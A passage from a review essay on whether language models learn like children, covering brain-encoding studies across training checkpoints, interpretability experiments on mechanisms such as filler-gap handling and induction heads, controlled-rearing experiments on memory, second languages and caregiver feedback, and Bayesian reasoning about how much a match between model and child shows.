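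The statistical support is modest. The tests were one-sided. With two-sided tests, the p-values would double, and only Llama's two results comparing ages 2–5 with ages 6–11 would stay below 0.05. Correcting for the three comparisons between age groups would lower the threshold to 0.017, which no result in the table meets. All the positive results involve the same group of two- to five-year-olds, so a few unusual children could produce all of them. Doctors placed each patient's electrodes according to medical need, which adds further variation between groups.

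A bigger limitation for the question of learning trajectories is that the study includes Llama at only two points in training, with random weights and after 15.6 trillion tokens. It can show that the trained model shares something with older brains that the random one lacks, but not that the model acquired it in the same order as a child, or that it ever passed through a state resembling a four-year-old's.

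The second row of the table shows that the results for word frequency and parts of speech improve with age in much the same way as those for Llama's activations. A trained model encodes both properties, so these could explain the age trend without the model sharing anything more sophisticated with the brain. The youngest children may also have understood less of *The Little Prince*, a demanding book for a three-year-old. Their brains would then respond less distinctively to its words even if they processed familiar words just as adults do. The similar phonetic results make poor recordings a less likely explanation for the difference, but they don't rule out poor comprehension.

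### How the match changes during training

Studies with many checkpoints fill in the missing part of the curve, though all of them use recordings from adult brains. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared eight Pythia models, at 34 checkpoints each, with recordings from the language network, a group of mostly left-sided brain areas that respond selectively to language. The match between models and recordings peaked after 2 to 8 billion tokens and then levelled off or declined, regardless of model size. Those token counts are roughly 15 to 60 times the number of words a twelve-year-old has heard.

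The rise in brain scores tracked scores on grammar tests more closely than scores on tests of world knowledge and reasoning, which kept improving long after brain scores had stopped. AlKhamissi and colleagues also found that better next-word prediction went with higher brain scores, but this relationship faded once models surpassed people at prediction. A fully trained model may therefore be less like a person than one of its early checkpoints is.

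*Triple Phase Transitions* (Nakagi, Tada and colleagues, 2025) found a more complicated curve in three models with about 7 billion parameters each. Six Japanese speakers watched 8.3 hours of films and television drama during fMRI, and the models read descriptions of the scenes. Encoding scores rose between about 1 and 10 billion training tokens, fell until about 300 billion and then rose slightly. Accuracy on a broad test of knowledge stagnated during the fall and increased sharply during the final rise. The pattern appeared only in languages that a model had learned well. Pythia's training stops before the final rise would begin, which may be why AlKhamissi and colleagues saw a decline but no recovery.

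The encoding scores start good, get worse and then recover slightly, which resembles a child's U-shaped learning curve. But Brian's error, "goed", suggested a specific cause, an overextended pattern, whereas many kinds of reorganisation could cause a drop in an encoding score. Nakagi and colleagues also focused on layers chosen partly because they changed most between checkpoints. This would tend to exaggerate the curve, though neighbouring layers behaved similarly.

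*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that brain similarity comes before ability and may be a necessary step towards it. In Pythia, measured similarity had begun rising 1% of the way through training and settled by about 10%. At that point, accuracy on two language tests had reached only half its maximum. But a model's accuracy on such a test rises only once its probabilities have shifted far enough to change its answers, so almost any gradual internal change would appear to come first, including changes unrelated to brains.

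The measure Shen and colleagues used, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is also a problem. It compares how similar a model's activations are for each pair of stimuli with how similar the brain's responses are for the same pair. When AlKhamissi and colleagues tested CKA on language recordings, models scored about the same with random tokens as with the real text, and untrained models outscored trained ones. In addition, the people in Shen and colleagues' data were looking at photographs, while the language models read captions.

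#### The left and right hemispheres

*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier, 2026) uses a more specific measure, the left hemisphere's encoding score minus the right's. The left hemisphere is dominant for language in most people, and the subtraction cancels out anything that raises both scores equally, such as a general response to hearing speech. The researchers calculated this difference at ten checkpoints of OLMo-2, using the averaged recordings of 49 English speakers who had listened to *The Little Prince*.

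The left hemisphere's advantage emerged at around 10 billion tokens, together with the ability to pass grammatical minimal pairs and to write well-formed sentences. To compare the timing, the researchers fitted the same S-shaped curve to each measure:

*y* = *y*_min + (*y*_max − *y*_min) / (1 + exp(−β(*x* − *x*₀)))

Here *x* is the logarithm of the number of tokens, *x*₀ is the midpoint of the change and β is its steepness. The asymmetry had nearly the same midpoint and steepness as the grammar scores. Scores for matching brackets rose much earlier, and scores on arithmetic and science questions followed different courses.

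A coincidence in timing is weak evidence on its own, since many things change at around 10 billion tokens. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier found stronger evidence when they repeated the analysis with French and Chinese listeners. OLMo-2 trained mostly on English and learned French and Chinese grammar later and more slowly, and the asymmetry also appeared later in those languages. If the asymmetry simply arose at a fixed point in training, it would have appeared at the same time in all three languages. This still doesn't show that the model uses grammar as the left hemisphere does. The model presumably learned French and Chinese word meanings later too, and the researchers warn that other experiments have found word meaning to matter more than word order for encoding scores.

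#### Prediction and feedback

*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared learning in models and people more directly, although the people were adults. The researchers taught 102 volunteers a small artificial language over seven days and scanned them on the first day. The volunteers judged whether sentences were grammatical and learned after each one whether they were right. The researchers also trained small transformers with the same architecture but different goals: to predict the next word, to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical using the correct answers, or to make the same classification using only a reward.

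The prediction model matched the volunteers' brain activity best, even though the volunteers were learning from feedback. The reward-trained model reached about 96% accuracy at judging sentences, above the volunteers' best average of 79%, but showed no significant match with their brain activity. Ten repeated runs gave the same result. Networks with the same architecture and similar accuracy can therefore differ in how well they match brain activity.

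As the prediction model trained, the changes in its activations corresponded first to sensory areas and later to language areas. All the brain recordings came from day one, so only the model was changing, and this sequence isn't evidence that the model and the learners developed in step. The prediction model was the best match for the group, but activity related to the feedback model was more useful for predicting individual performance. Adding that activity improved the prediction of each person's performance on day seven from a correlation of 0.27 to 0.43, while adding activity related to the prediction model gave no significant improvement.

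### What else could produce the match

The main criticism of all these studies is that the model and the brain respond to the same stimulus. Anything in a story that affects both, such as when words begin, how common they are or what the topic is, can produce a linear fit between them even if they process language quite differently.

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this criticism. The study used the English, French and Chinese recordings of *The Little Prince* and a multilingual model called mBERT. Activations differed more between layers that were further apart, but most brain areas' scores barely changed from layer to layer. Nakagi and colleagues also found that activations differed considerably between their second and third phases while brain scores changed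 little. If a model can reorganise its processing without affecting the score, we cannot tell from a stable score which processing the model uses.

mBERT also did not consistently outperform FastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every context. The comparison may understate the value of context, since mBERT could use only the current sentence, about 15 words on average. The highest scores were in the primary auditory cortex, although mBERT receives only text. This is probably because the analysis places each word's activations at the moment the listener heard the word, so the regression has information about the rhythm of the speech.

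*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) required a model's activations to beat eight kinds of control, including the same activations shifted in time and random numbers that change as smoothly as real ones. None of the 414 comparisons passed, nor did any of the 146 final combined results. The analysis could detect real structure, since in one of the datasets one person's brain activity in one session predicted the pattern in another session. But even before the controls, only 35 of the 414 scores were above zero. The result is therefore mostly a failure to obtain the usual fit, and it does little to explain why other researchers obtain one. Jia's list of controls is still useful for them to adopt.

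Comparing checkpoints is the best reply to the criticism. The story, its timing and its word frequencies are identical at step 1,000 and step 100,000, so they cannot by themselves explain why a score rises between the two. The change must come from something the model learned. AlKhamissi and colleagues also report that random tokens lower the score, which rules out a fit based on timing alone. There is also evidence that models use the information that helps them predict brain activity. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models trained to predict brain activity less well while keeping their general ability to predict text. It reports that these models became worse at linguistic tasks than comparison models that had kept their match with the brain.

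This reply shows that the match depends on learning and matters to the model's performance, but shared features could still be responsible in a subtler way. A model may simply be learning to represent word frequency and parts of speech, which the brain also tracks, and removing that information would damage both its brain score and its grammar. Researchers can test for this by adding such features to the regression and calculating what the model contributes beyond them:

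unique contribution = *R*²(features and model) − *R*²(features alone)

Suppose simple word features explain 6% of the variance in a brain area, the model alone explains 7%, and the two together explain 8%. The model's unique contribution is 2 percentage points. If that figure stays flat across checkpoints while the variance explained by the model alone rises, the increase comes only from variance that the simple features already explain.

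Applying the same calculation to Evanson and colleagues' recordings would make them far more informative. None of these studies has compared a series of checkpoints with children's brains. With three age groups and, say, twenty checkpoints, a researcher could find the checkpoint that contributes most in each group. If models and children develop in parallel, the best checkpoint for the two- to five-year-olds should come earlier than the best one for adults. If the finished model is best for every age group but fits the youngest less well, the age difference reflects how much the children's brains respond to words, not the order in which the model learned.

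## Testing for a shared mechanism inside the model and by changing its training

An encoding score can't show whether a model chooses its next word using the information that predicts brain activity. Probing has the same weakness, as *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* explains. In probing, researchers train a small classifier to identify a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations, but the classifier may succeed even if the model doesn't use that property. Finding out what the model uses requires an experiment, in which researchers alter a checkpoint's activations and see whether its answer changes, or alter the training and see whether the model develops differently.

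### How swapping activations works

Sahin and colleagues found the attention heads that affect answers about beliefs by copying each head's output from one story into another. The same method works on simple facts. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying one component's output from the first sentence into the second makes the model answer "Paris", that component carries enough information about the landmark to change the answer. To check whether the component is necessary, the researcher can blank it out while the model processes the first sentence. Even if the component passed the swapping test, the model may still answer "Paris", because other components may carry the same information.

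One component often does several jobs, so swapping its whole output can change more than the researcher intended. A method called distributed alignment search swaps only the part that lies along one direction **a** (a vector of length 1):

**h**_new = **h**_base + **a** [**a** · (**h**_source − **h**_base)]

Here **h**_base holds the activations for the sentence the researcher wants to alter, and **h**_source holds those for the sentence that supplies the replacement. If **h**_base = (2, 1), **h**_source = (5, 3) and **a** = (1, 0), the result is (5, 1), because the first number comes from the source sentence and the second stays the same. The researcher uses training to find the direction that best changes the model's answer, keeping the model's weights fixed, and then tests that direction on new sentences.

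### Sentences with a missing object

In "What did she eat?", "what" refers to the thing eaten, but it comes at the start of the sentence, leaving the usual object position after "eat" empty. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty position the gap. "This apple, she ate", an example of topicalization, also has a gap. Many linguists think one abstract mechanism handles all such sentences, and adults process several kinds of them in similar ways.

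Desai and Nair looked for a common mechanism in a small GPT-2 model that had learned from the standard BabyLM collection, using 19 checkpoints between 1 million and 100 million words. After "Did the teacher like", the model should expect an object such as "him". After "Who did the teacher like", it should expect a question mark. They searched each layer for a direction that would make the first sentence behave like the second, and measured its effect by adding two logarithms:

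effect = log [*p*(him) / *p*(?)] before the swap + log [*p*(?) / *p*(him)] after it

If "him" is 20 times as probable as the question mark before the swap, and the question mark is 20 times as probable as "him" afterwards, the odds change 400-fold. In natural logarithms, the effect is about 3 + 3 = 6.

The effect was about 0.8 at 1 million words and 3 at 10 million. It passed 8, which Desai and Nair count as strong, only after about 50 million. To see whether the two kinds of sentence shared a mechanism, they took the direction they had found with one kind and tried it on the other. These are the effects at 100 million words, converted to changes in the odds on the assumption that the logarithms are natural:

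| Direction found with | Tested on | Effect | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Questions | 10.56 | 39,000-fold |
| Topicalization | Topicalization | 9.79 | 18,000-fold |
| Topicalization | Questions | 7.82 | 2,500-fold |
| Questions | Topicalization | 6.21 | 500-fold |

The directions transfer, so the model handles the two patterns partly in the same way, but much of what it has learned is specific to each. Transfer was also stronger when both sentences were about people or both about things. A fully abstract mechanism would not depend on this match. Transfer was better from topicalization to questions than the reverse, which surprised Desai and Nair. They had expected questions, the common pattern, to help with topicalization, which is almost absent from speech to children.

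The shared part may also represent that the sentence can end, rather than that the verb already has its object. The gap always comes at the end of these sentences, so a direction representing either one would raise the probability of a question mark or full stop. Desai and Nair mention punctuation as a possible confound. Sentences that continue after the gap, such as "What did she eat with a fork?", would distinguish the two explanations.

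Children show sensitivity to fillers and gaps by about 18 months. If they hear 100 million words in twelve years at an even rate, a child of that age has heard about 12.5 million, while the model needed about 50 million, or six years' worth, for a strong effect. This comparison is too weak to support Desai and Nair's conclusion that human learners need biases specific to language. The threshold of 8 comes from measurements on Pythia models, and nobody can measure an infant on the same scale. An infant who looks longer at one sentence than another shows some sensitivity, and the model may have had that much at 10 million words. The infants could also learn from faces, objects and tone of voice, while the model had only text. Most of the evidence for an early shared mechanism in children comes from questions and relative clauses, so it doesn't cover topicalization well either.

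### Stages inside a small model

Desai and Nair knew which mechanism they were looking for, but Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for stages in training without deciding in advance what the model would learn. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, they trained a transformer with two layers of attention heads and about 3 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they estimated how freely its weights could vary without making its predictions worse.

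The idea is easiest to see with two weights. If the loss is *w*₁² + *w*₂², the settings with a loss below ε form a disc whose area shrinks in proportion to ε. If the loss is only *w*₁², the second weight can take any value, and the acceptable settings form a strip whose width shrinks more slowly, in proportion to ε^½. The exponent, 1 in the first case and ½ in the second, is called the local learning coefficient. A lower value means more freedom. Hoogland and colleagues marked the points in training where this number briefly levelled off, treated them as boundaries between stages, and then looked for what had changed in between:

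| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens and began to use word position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some heads in the first layer increasingly attended to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Heads in the second layer began to copy earlier sequences |
| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

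The copying heads are called induction heads. Suppose a text mentions "Marta Ruiz" and, a page later, "Marta" again. A head in the first layer has marked "Ruiz" as the word that came after "Marta". When the model reaches the second "Marta", an induction head finds the word with that mark and makes "Ruiz" more probable as the next word. This works for names that were not in the training data.

The heads that later did this job began to exchange information between training steps 900 and 6,500, before the model's answers or the heads' attention patterns measurably changed. A researcher with only learning curves would date the mechanism too late. Similar stages appeared in other runs, but Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that every transformer goes through them. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability* describes a related study of 34 models. Copying appeared abruptly in every model with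 more than one layer, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is roughly 20 to 40 times the number of words a twelve-year-old has heard.

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) visualized the same model's development. They estimated how small changes to the weights of each of its 16 attention heads affect the probability of a particular token. If changes that make predictions worse overall also make the token less probable, the head supports that token. If they make it more probable, the head works against it. Each token in its context has a profile of 16 numbers, one per head, and the researchers compare this profile to the pattern of active genes in a cell. They drew a map that places tokens with similar profiles close together.

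The map looks like a snake that thickens during training. Most of the thickening came between steps 9,000 and 17,500, as repeated sequences separated from other tokens and the copying heads formed. A fin made of spaces that follow other spaces also grew out of the body, which suggests that the model learns to count them. The maps had much the same layout in all four training runs, although different heads did the copying. Wang and colleagues call this layout a body plan and suggest that it follows partly from the architecture and the data. The maps come from one tiny design, and the technique for drawing them distorts distances, so only their large features are reliable.

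The filler-gap mechanism has a behavioural counterpart in humans, since infants and adults respond to the same kinds of sentence. The link is much weaker for the other findings. Hoogland and colleagues propose no human counterpart for their stages. The first stage has a loose parallel in infants. In 1996, Jenny Saffran and colleagues found that eight-month-olds learn which syllables tend to follow one another. Infants and models can therefore learn similar things, but this doesn't show whether infants go on to longer sequences and then to copying. The embryology study compares the model's development to the growth of an embryo rather than to a child's learning. The fin it describes depends on how the model's text represents spaces, which don't exist in speech.

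### Raising models differently

Intervening on a model's activations tests what the model uses at one moment. Controlled rearing, in which researchers vary the conditions a model is trained under, can test why the model developed as it did. Raugel and colleagues used it to compare kinds of training image. Researchers can also change the order of the training data, the feedback or the model's memory, and check whether the model responds as a theory of child development predicts.

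#### Memory that grows

In 1990 the psychologist Elissa Newport proposed that children learn grammar well partly because they remember so little at once. A small memory would keep them focused on short, basic patterns, while adults get lost in the detail. Mita, Yoshida and Oseki (2025), in *Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition*, tested this in small GPT-2 models that learned from 5 million words of speech to children. They subtracted a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between two words:

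score = (match between the two words) − *m* × distance

With a large *m*, the model relies mostly on nearby words. Mita and colleagues reduced *m* after each of ten passes through the text, so that the model's memory grew quickly at first and then more slowly, as a child's does. They compared it with models whose memory had no limit, a fixed limit, steady growth, or the growth schedule in reverse. The table gives accuracy on grammatical minimal pairs, averaged over three runs:

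| Memory | All 13 categories | Gaps | Case ("he" or "him") | Ellipsis | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 56.5% | 72.1% | 70.8% | 73.3% | 49.7% |
| Fixed limit | 56.8% | 74.7% | 70.3% | 71.4% | 49.9% |
| Grows steadily | 61.6% | 90.8% | 88.6% | 47.6% | 49.6% |
| Grows quickly, then slowly | 62.2% | 93.6% | 95.2% | 43.1% | 50.0% |
| Shrinks | 56.5% | 72.0% | 70.6% | 73.3% | 49.7% |

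Growing memory raised the average by nearly six points, and a version of the experiment with Wikipedia text showed a similar pattern. The models with a larger or fixed memory were ahead after the first pass, but the model with growing memory later overtook them. This fits Newport's idea that an early limitation can eventually help learning.

However, all the models scored at chance on subject–verb agreement and barely better on irregular forms, at about 52%. Growing the memory also made performance on ellipsis ("Roger fixed more") much worse, probably because learning those sentences requires a long memory from the start. The childlike growth curve beat steady growth by only 0.6 points, so the result offers little support for that curve.

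The model with shrinking memory was meant to show that the direction of change matters, but it scored within 0.2 points of the model with no memory limit in all 13 categories. A model that had lost most of its memory should differ more in at least one category. The most likely explanation is that the reversed schedule left the penalty too small to matter for most of the training, in which case the result is almost no evidence about the effects of shrinking memory. The experiment also didn't vary the age at which a model was first exposed to language, so despite the paper's title, it tests a possible cause of efficient early learning, not a critical period.

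#### Learning a second language late

People who start a second language after childhood usually end up less proficient than those who start early. They also keep their first language even if they stop hearing it, whereas young children can lose theirs. Researchers in France, for example, studied Korean-born adoptees who no longer recognised Korean, though some had lived in Korea for as long as eight years. These age differences may arise because the brain becomes less adaptable as it matures, or because learning a first language is enough to make any learner less adaptable.

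*Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) tested the second view with GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words. Each model trained on 600 million tokens of English and as many of German or Finnish, going through each language six times. Some models got the two languages mixed together from the start, like a child in a bilingual home. Others got all of the first language before any of the second, like a child who moves abroad.

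The late learners did at least as well in the second language as the early bilinguals, which is the opposite of the human pattern. The models quickly lost almost all of their first language when training in it stopped, but kept it when that training continued alongside the second language. Going through each language 48 times, which delayed the second language much longer, didn't make the models more resistant to change. In a further test with many first languages, starting with the programming language Java improved English grammar scores more than starting with most human languages did, though the differences between languages looked mostly random.

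Constantinescu and colleagues then made the models less adaptable on purpose. After training on the first language, they added a penalty for changing the weights that had mattered most to it:

loss = (loss on the second language) + λ Σ *Fᵢ*(*θᵢ* − *θᵢ**)²

Here *θᵢ** is a weight's value at the end of the first stage, *Fᵢ* estimates how important that weight was and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With this penalty, the models kept much of their first language and learned the second less well. One cause can therefore produce both effects seen in humans. But holding weights close to their old values will almost inevitably preserve the old language and obstruct a new one, so this is weak evidence that the human brain works this way. Constantinescu and colleagues also call their evidence for biological maturation weak.

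Their evidence against the second view is stronger, because a single successful learner that stays adaptable is enough to refute the claim that all successful learners must become less adaptable. The evidence is still incomplete, because Constantinescu and colleagues reset the learning rate to a high value at the start of the second language. This is standard practice, but it makes the model more adaptable again, while leaving the rate low would have built in a loss of adaptability. It would be more informative to try several rates and report how the difference between early and late learners depends on them.

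#### Learning from feedback and conversation

Parents rarely correct a child's grammar, but they do respond to what the child says. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether such responses help a model, partly because the experiments measure different things.

Ma, Wang and Chai (2024), in *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, paired an untrained GPT-2 "student" with a "teacher" of the same design that had already completed 100,000 training steps. After every three ordinary steps, the student continued a sentence from its first five tokens, and the teacher wrote its own continuation. Another model estimated how far through training a GPT-2 would normally be when it produced each text. The reward was

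*r* = log (estimated step / current step)

so writing ahead of one's age earned a positive reward. Ma and colleagues updated the student on both continuations. On the BabyLM text, common words reached the halfway point between their highest and lowest surprisal after about 126 steps, compared with 870 without feedback. The student's own attempts alone gave almost no benefit (about 790 steps), and the teacher's examples alone gave part of it (about 400).

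A halfway threshold favours common words, as it did in Chang and Bergen's study. When Ma and colleagues averaged over thresholds from 50% to 95%, the sevenfold speed-up fell to 1.7-fold, and the difference in vocabulary had disappeared by the end of training. The teacher also passed on what it had learned from much more text. Parents also know more than their children, but they don't score each sentence by the age at which it would normally appear. Ma and colleagues warn against applying their result to children.

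*Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result for a model trained only on exchanges between children and caregivers, 10 million words in total. The model scored 56% on the standard English minimal pairs, against 72% for a comparison model trained on the wider BabyLM collection. The dialogue model was better at telling a child's real reply from a random one, at 64% against 58%. The two models differed in more than conversation, so the gap in grammar can't be attributed to dialogue alone. Comparisons of the dialogue model before and after further training isolate the effect of that training better. Training it to prefer real replies raised its score on replies to 68% and didn't change its grammar score. Four kinds of reward, including one for resembling a larger model's answers, improved neither grammar nor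 the choice of replies.

A more recent experiment kept the responses of real parents apart. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, first trained small models on speech to children. They then rewarded each model for producing sentences of the kind that tend to earn a particular response in recorded conversations. The table shows the estimated change in the share of grammatical sentences the models produced, in percentage points:

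| What the reward favoured | After 1 million words | After 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Parent reuses the child's sentence structure | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Parent doesn't ask for clarification ("what?") | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Parent acknowledges ("okay") | +1.7 (not significant) | +1.7 (not significant) |
| Parent responds warmly | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Parent stays on the child's topic | −9.2 | −6.1 |

Parents who speak grammatically are more likely to reuse a child's sentence structure when it is correct, so rewarding that reuse unintentionally provides information about grammar. Rewarding parents' replies for staying on topic may have had the opposite effect because parents also stay on topic when they rephrase a child's mistake.

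None of these rewards reliably improved the models' scores on minimal pairs, although an artificial reward that targeted grammatical errors did. Feedback changed how soon common words became predictable and what the models tended to say, but conversational rewards produced no general improvement in grammar, so the studies conflict less than they first appear to. A model or a child can produce a larger share of correct sentences just by sticking to safer ones, so a recording of a child's fluent speech is poor evidence of how the child would handle an unfamiliar sentence.

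### What researchers can test in both models and children

Developers can copy a model, inspect its internals and retrain it, but nobody can do this with a child. Parents give children all kinds of feedback together, and Liu and colleagues point out that separating the kinds over years of development would be difficult and unethical. Even electrodes inside the brain record only small parts of it, so researchers have to infer the child's mechanism from behaviour and coarse recordings. To test whether models and people share a mechanism, they need to turn what they find inside a model into a testable prediction about human behaviour.

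The past tense offers such a prediction. A researcher could find the components that a checkpoint needs to produce "ricked" from "rick" and disable them. If the model applies a rule and stores exceptions separately, it should lose "ricked" and "goed" but keep "went". If the same components handle all verbs, it should get worse at "went" too. Researchers can't disable a rule in a child, but they can teach the child more regular verbs, and the two theories disagree about the effect. Over a few weeks, an experimenter could teach children some made-up irregular verbs and then give one group many new regular verbs. If that group made more errors on the irregular verbs, the result would point to a single network that handles both kinds. Researchers could train checkpoints on the same sentences.

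If a shared mechanism handles sentences with gaps, practice with one pattern should help with another. An experimenter could test this by reading children stories with extra topicalized sentences, then measuring how well they understand questions. If children are like the model at 100 million words, the practice should help less with questions than with topicalized sentences, and it should help more with questions when both sentences are about people or both are about things.

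Researchers can make some comparisons using differences that already exist between families. An earlier study of recorded conversations found that the more parents reused their children's sentence structures, the better the children's grammar was later, as we would expect from the reward experiment. But children who already speak well give their parents more correct structures to reuse, so the children could be influencing the parents. To help separate these explanations, researchers could record families repeatedly and compare children whose grammar was equally good at the start.

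A model that scores poorly on its first language after learning a second may still retain traces of the first. Researchers could test this by checking whether it relearns that language faster than an otherwise identical model that was never trained on it. They could give the same test to adults who lost a language through adoption and compare them with adults who never heard that language.

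## Deciding what a match or a mismatch shows

A model that forms the past tense as children do should make the errors children make, but childlike errors do not prove that the model works like a child. Researchers are often tempted to draw that conclusion, which is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, find this fallacy throughout comparisons of networks with brains. They illustrate it with two mantelpiece clocks that look alike and show the same time. Because one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip, studying the cogs reveals nothing about the chip.

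They also point out a double standard. When a network's activity correlates with brain recordings, researchers tend to conclude that the network does what the brain does. But when changes too small for people to see make a network label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon, researchers rarely conclude that it works differently from the brain, and instead say that it needs improving.

A match is still evidence of a shared mechanism, even though it doesn't prove one. The strength of that evidence depends on how the researchers made the comparison and how often a learner with a different mechanism would also match.

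### Four stages of a comparison

Raj Shah, Alex Warstadt, Michael Frank and Sashank Varma divide such comparisons into four stages in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, from August 2026. Applied to the past tense, they look like this:

1. Adapt the task. Berko's children completed a sentence about a picture, and a model can complete the same sentence as text. The new version has to keep the items that made the original informative, such as "bing", which tempts people to say "bang".
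2. State the linking hypothesis, the assumption that connects the model's output to the human measurement. For example, the probability of "goed" relative to "went" might stand for how often a child says "goed".
3. Measure the fit, including which verbs and which kinds of error match.
4. Compare rival models, or versions of one model with different training or missing parts, to find out which features the match depends on.

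A model that passes the first three stages shows only that a system of its kind can produce the pattern. An earlier version of the framework, by Shah and Varma, had only these three stages. They ranked prediction above explanation because a model that matches people on many tasks can be used to predict what people will do on the next one. The 2026 version adds the fourth stage because good predictions don't explain behaviour. For the same reason, matching learning trajectories count only as correlational evidence of a shared mechanism until researchers change the training or the architecture and see the predicted effect.

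Much depends on the second stage, because a model can fit human data well under one linking hypothesis and badly under another. Four are in common use:

| What researchers measure in the model | What it stands for in people | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two internal representations | Judgments of similarity, or the time people need to compare two numbers | Results depend on the layer and on how the model splits words |
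| Surprisal | Reading time, or whether a sentence sounds right | Models disagree, and larger ones don't always predict reading times better |
| Answers to a prompt | Answers to the same instructions | Small changes in wording can change the answer |
| Length of the written reasoning before an answer | Response time or effort | The reasoning may misrepresent what produced the answer |

Prompting a model most closely resembles an experiment with people. But an early checkpoint can't follow instructions or write out its reasoning, so studies of learning trajectories mostly have to rely on similarity and surprisal, which are less like the measurements taken from people. A claim based on them is stronger if both give the same result.

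### How far a match should change the odds

Bayes' rule gives the weight of a result as a ratio:

odds after = odds before × *p*(result | shared mechanism) / *p*(result | different mechanism)

The figures in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose a reader initially gives a shared mechanism a 20% chance, and a U-shaped curve would appear 90% of the time if the mechanism is shared and 60% of the time if it isn't. The probability of a shared mechanism and a U-shaped curve is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the probability of a U-shaped curve without a shared mechanism is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. After seeing a U-shaped curve, the reader should raise the chance of a shared mechanism from 20% to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48), or about 27%.

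A more diagnostic pattern would do much more. Suppose that "goed" becomes common while "pang" stays as rare as it is in children, and that this happens just as the model begins to extend "-ed" to new verbs. If the chances of this are 70% and 10%, the same calculation gives 64%. Each row of the table starts again from 20%:

| Result | Chance if shared | Chance if different | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
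| U-shaped curve | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Diagnostic errors | 70% | 10% | 64% |
| No U-shaped curve | 10% | 40% | 6% |
| No diagnostic errors | 30% | 90% | 8% |
| No U-shaped curve, when the training data would often hide one | 35% | 40% | 18% |

Studies seldom estimate the third column. In *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), Roberts and Pashler made the same complaint about psychological theories in general. They argued that a good fit doesn't show which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, or how likely other results were. The learner with two weights and the networks trained on regression problems are reasons to estimate a high chance of U-shaped curves under a different mechanism.

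Researchers can also count the same evidence several times. If ten verbs each show a U-shaped curve and each curve multiplies the odds by 1.5, the 20% rises to 94%. But all ten may dip because the same influx of regular verbs changed the same weights. In that case, the ten curves together are little more evidence than one. The calculation that multiplied 1/6 by itself for 46 copies of GPT-2 had this problem.

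Readers who start with different probabilities will also end with different ones. After seeing the diagnostic errors, a reader who started at 5% moves to 27%, and one who started at 50% moves to 88%. A study is therefore more useful if it reports how much more probable the result is under one mechanism than under the other, and lets readers supply their own starting probability.

### What a mismatch can come from

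Researchers disagree about whether a model's failures or its successes are more informative. Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman have argued for successes, because one success shows that some neural network can do the task, while a failure might only reflect the current state of the technology. In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) argue that failures are more informative. They reason that success doesn't reveal the method, just as a student who cheated can get the same mark as one who understood the material. A failure, in their view, at least shows that this model with this training is a poor model of a person.

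How much a match or a mismatch shows depends on the claim. One genuine success is enough to show that a learner without built-in grammar can learn a construction. For the claim that a model works like a child, the weight of each result depends on the pattern. In the table, a U-shaped curve multiplies the odds of that claim by 1.5 and the absence of one divides them by 4, so a mismatch counts for more. For the diagnostic errors, a match multiplies the odds by 7 and a mismatch divides them by 3, so a match counts for more.

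Both calculations assume that a learner with the child's mechanism would have shown the pattern under the model's conditions. The last row of the table drops that assumption. Suppose the training data would often hide the U, so that even a learner with the same mechanism would show it only 65% of the time. Then not seeing the U lowers the probability of a shared mechanism only from 20% to about 18%, and seeing it raises that probability only to 21%.

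Once the test itself has been ruled out as the cause, a mismatch can have at least five sources:

| Source | Difference between child and model | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Children hear far fewer words, nearly all of them in conversation | Retrain on speech to children |
| Senses and body | Children see and handle the things that words name, and have to pronounce the words | Add images or sound |
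| Starting state | A brain has a long evolutionary history and keeps maturing, while a network starts with random weights | Change the architecture, or how adaptable the network is at each point in training |
| Objective | Children use language to get things and to be understood, while a model learns to predict text | Train the same network towards another goal |
| Mechanism | The steps that produce the answer may differ | Intervene on the model's internal parts |

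Children learned concrete words early and models did not, but this difference could easily come from children's sensory experience. Small networks with the same architecture but different training objectives differed in how well they matched brain activity, which suggests that the objective affects the match.

The experiments on learning a second language late show how hard it can be to choose among these sources. Unlike people, the models were not at a disadvantage when they started late. A maturing brain would explain the difference, which would then be one of starting state. But Constantinescu and colleagues also mention social explanations, which would make the difference one of objective or data. Older learners may be less willing to experiment, less keen to fit in, or less likely to live among speakers of the language.

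For the past tense, researchers could estimate the effect of the data directly. They could build a learner with an explicit rule and a memory for exceptions, and train it on the verbs in a language model's training text, with the same frequencies. If this learner shows no U-shaped curve either, the absence of one in the language model is weak evidence about the model's mechanism.

### Why different learners might converge

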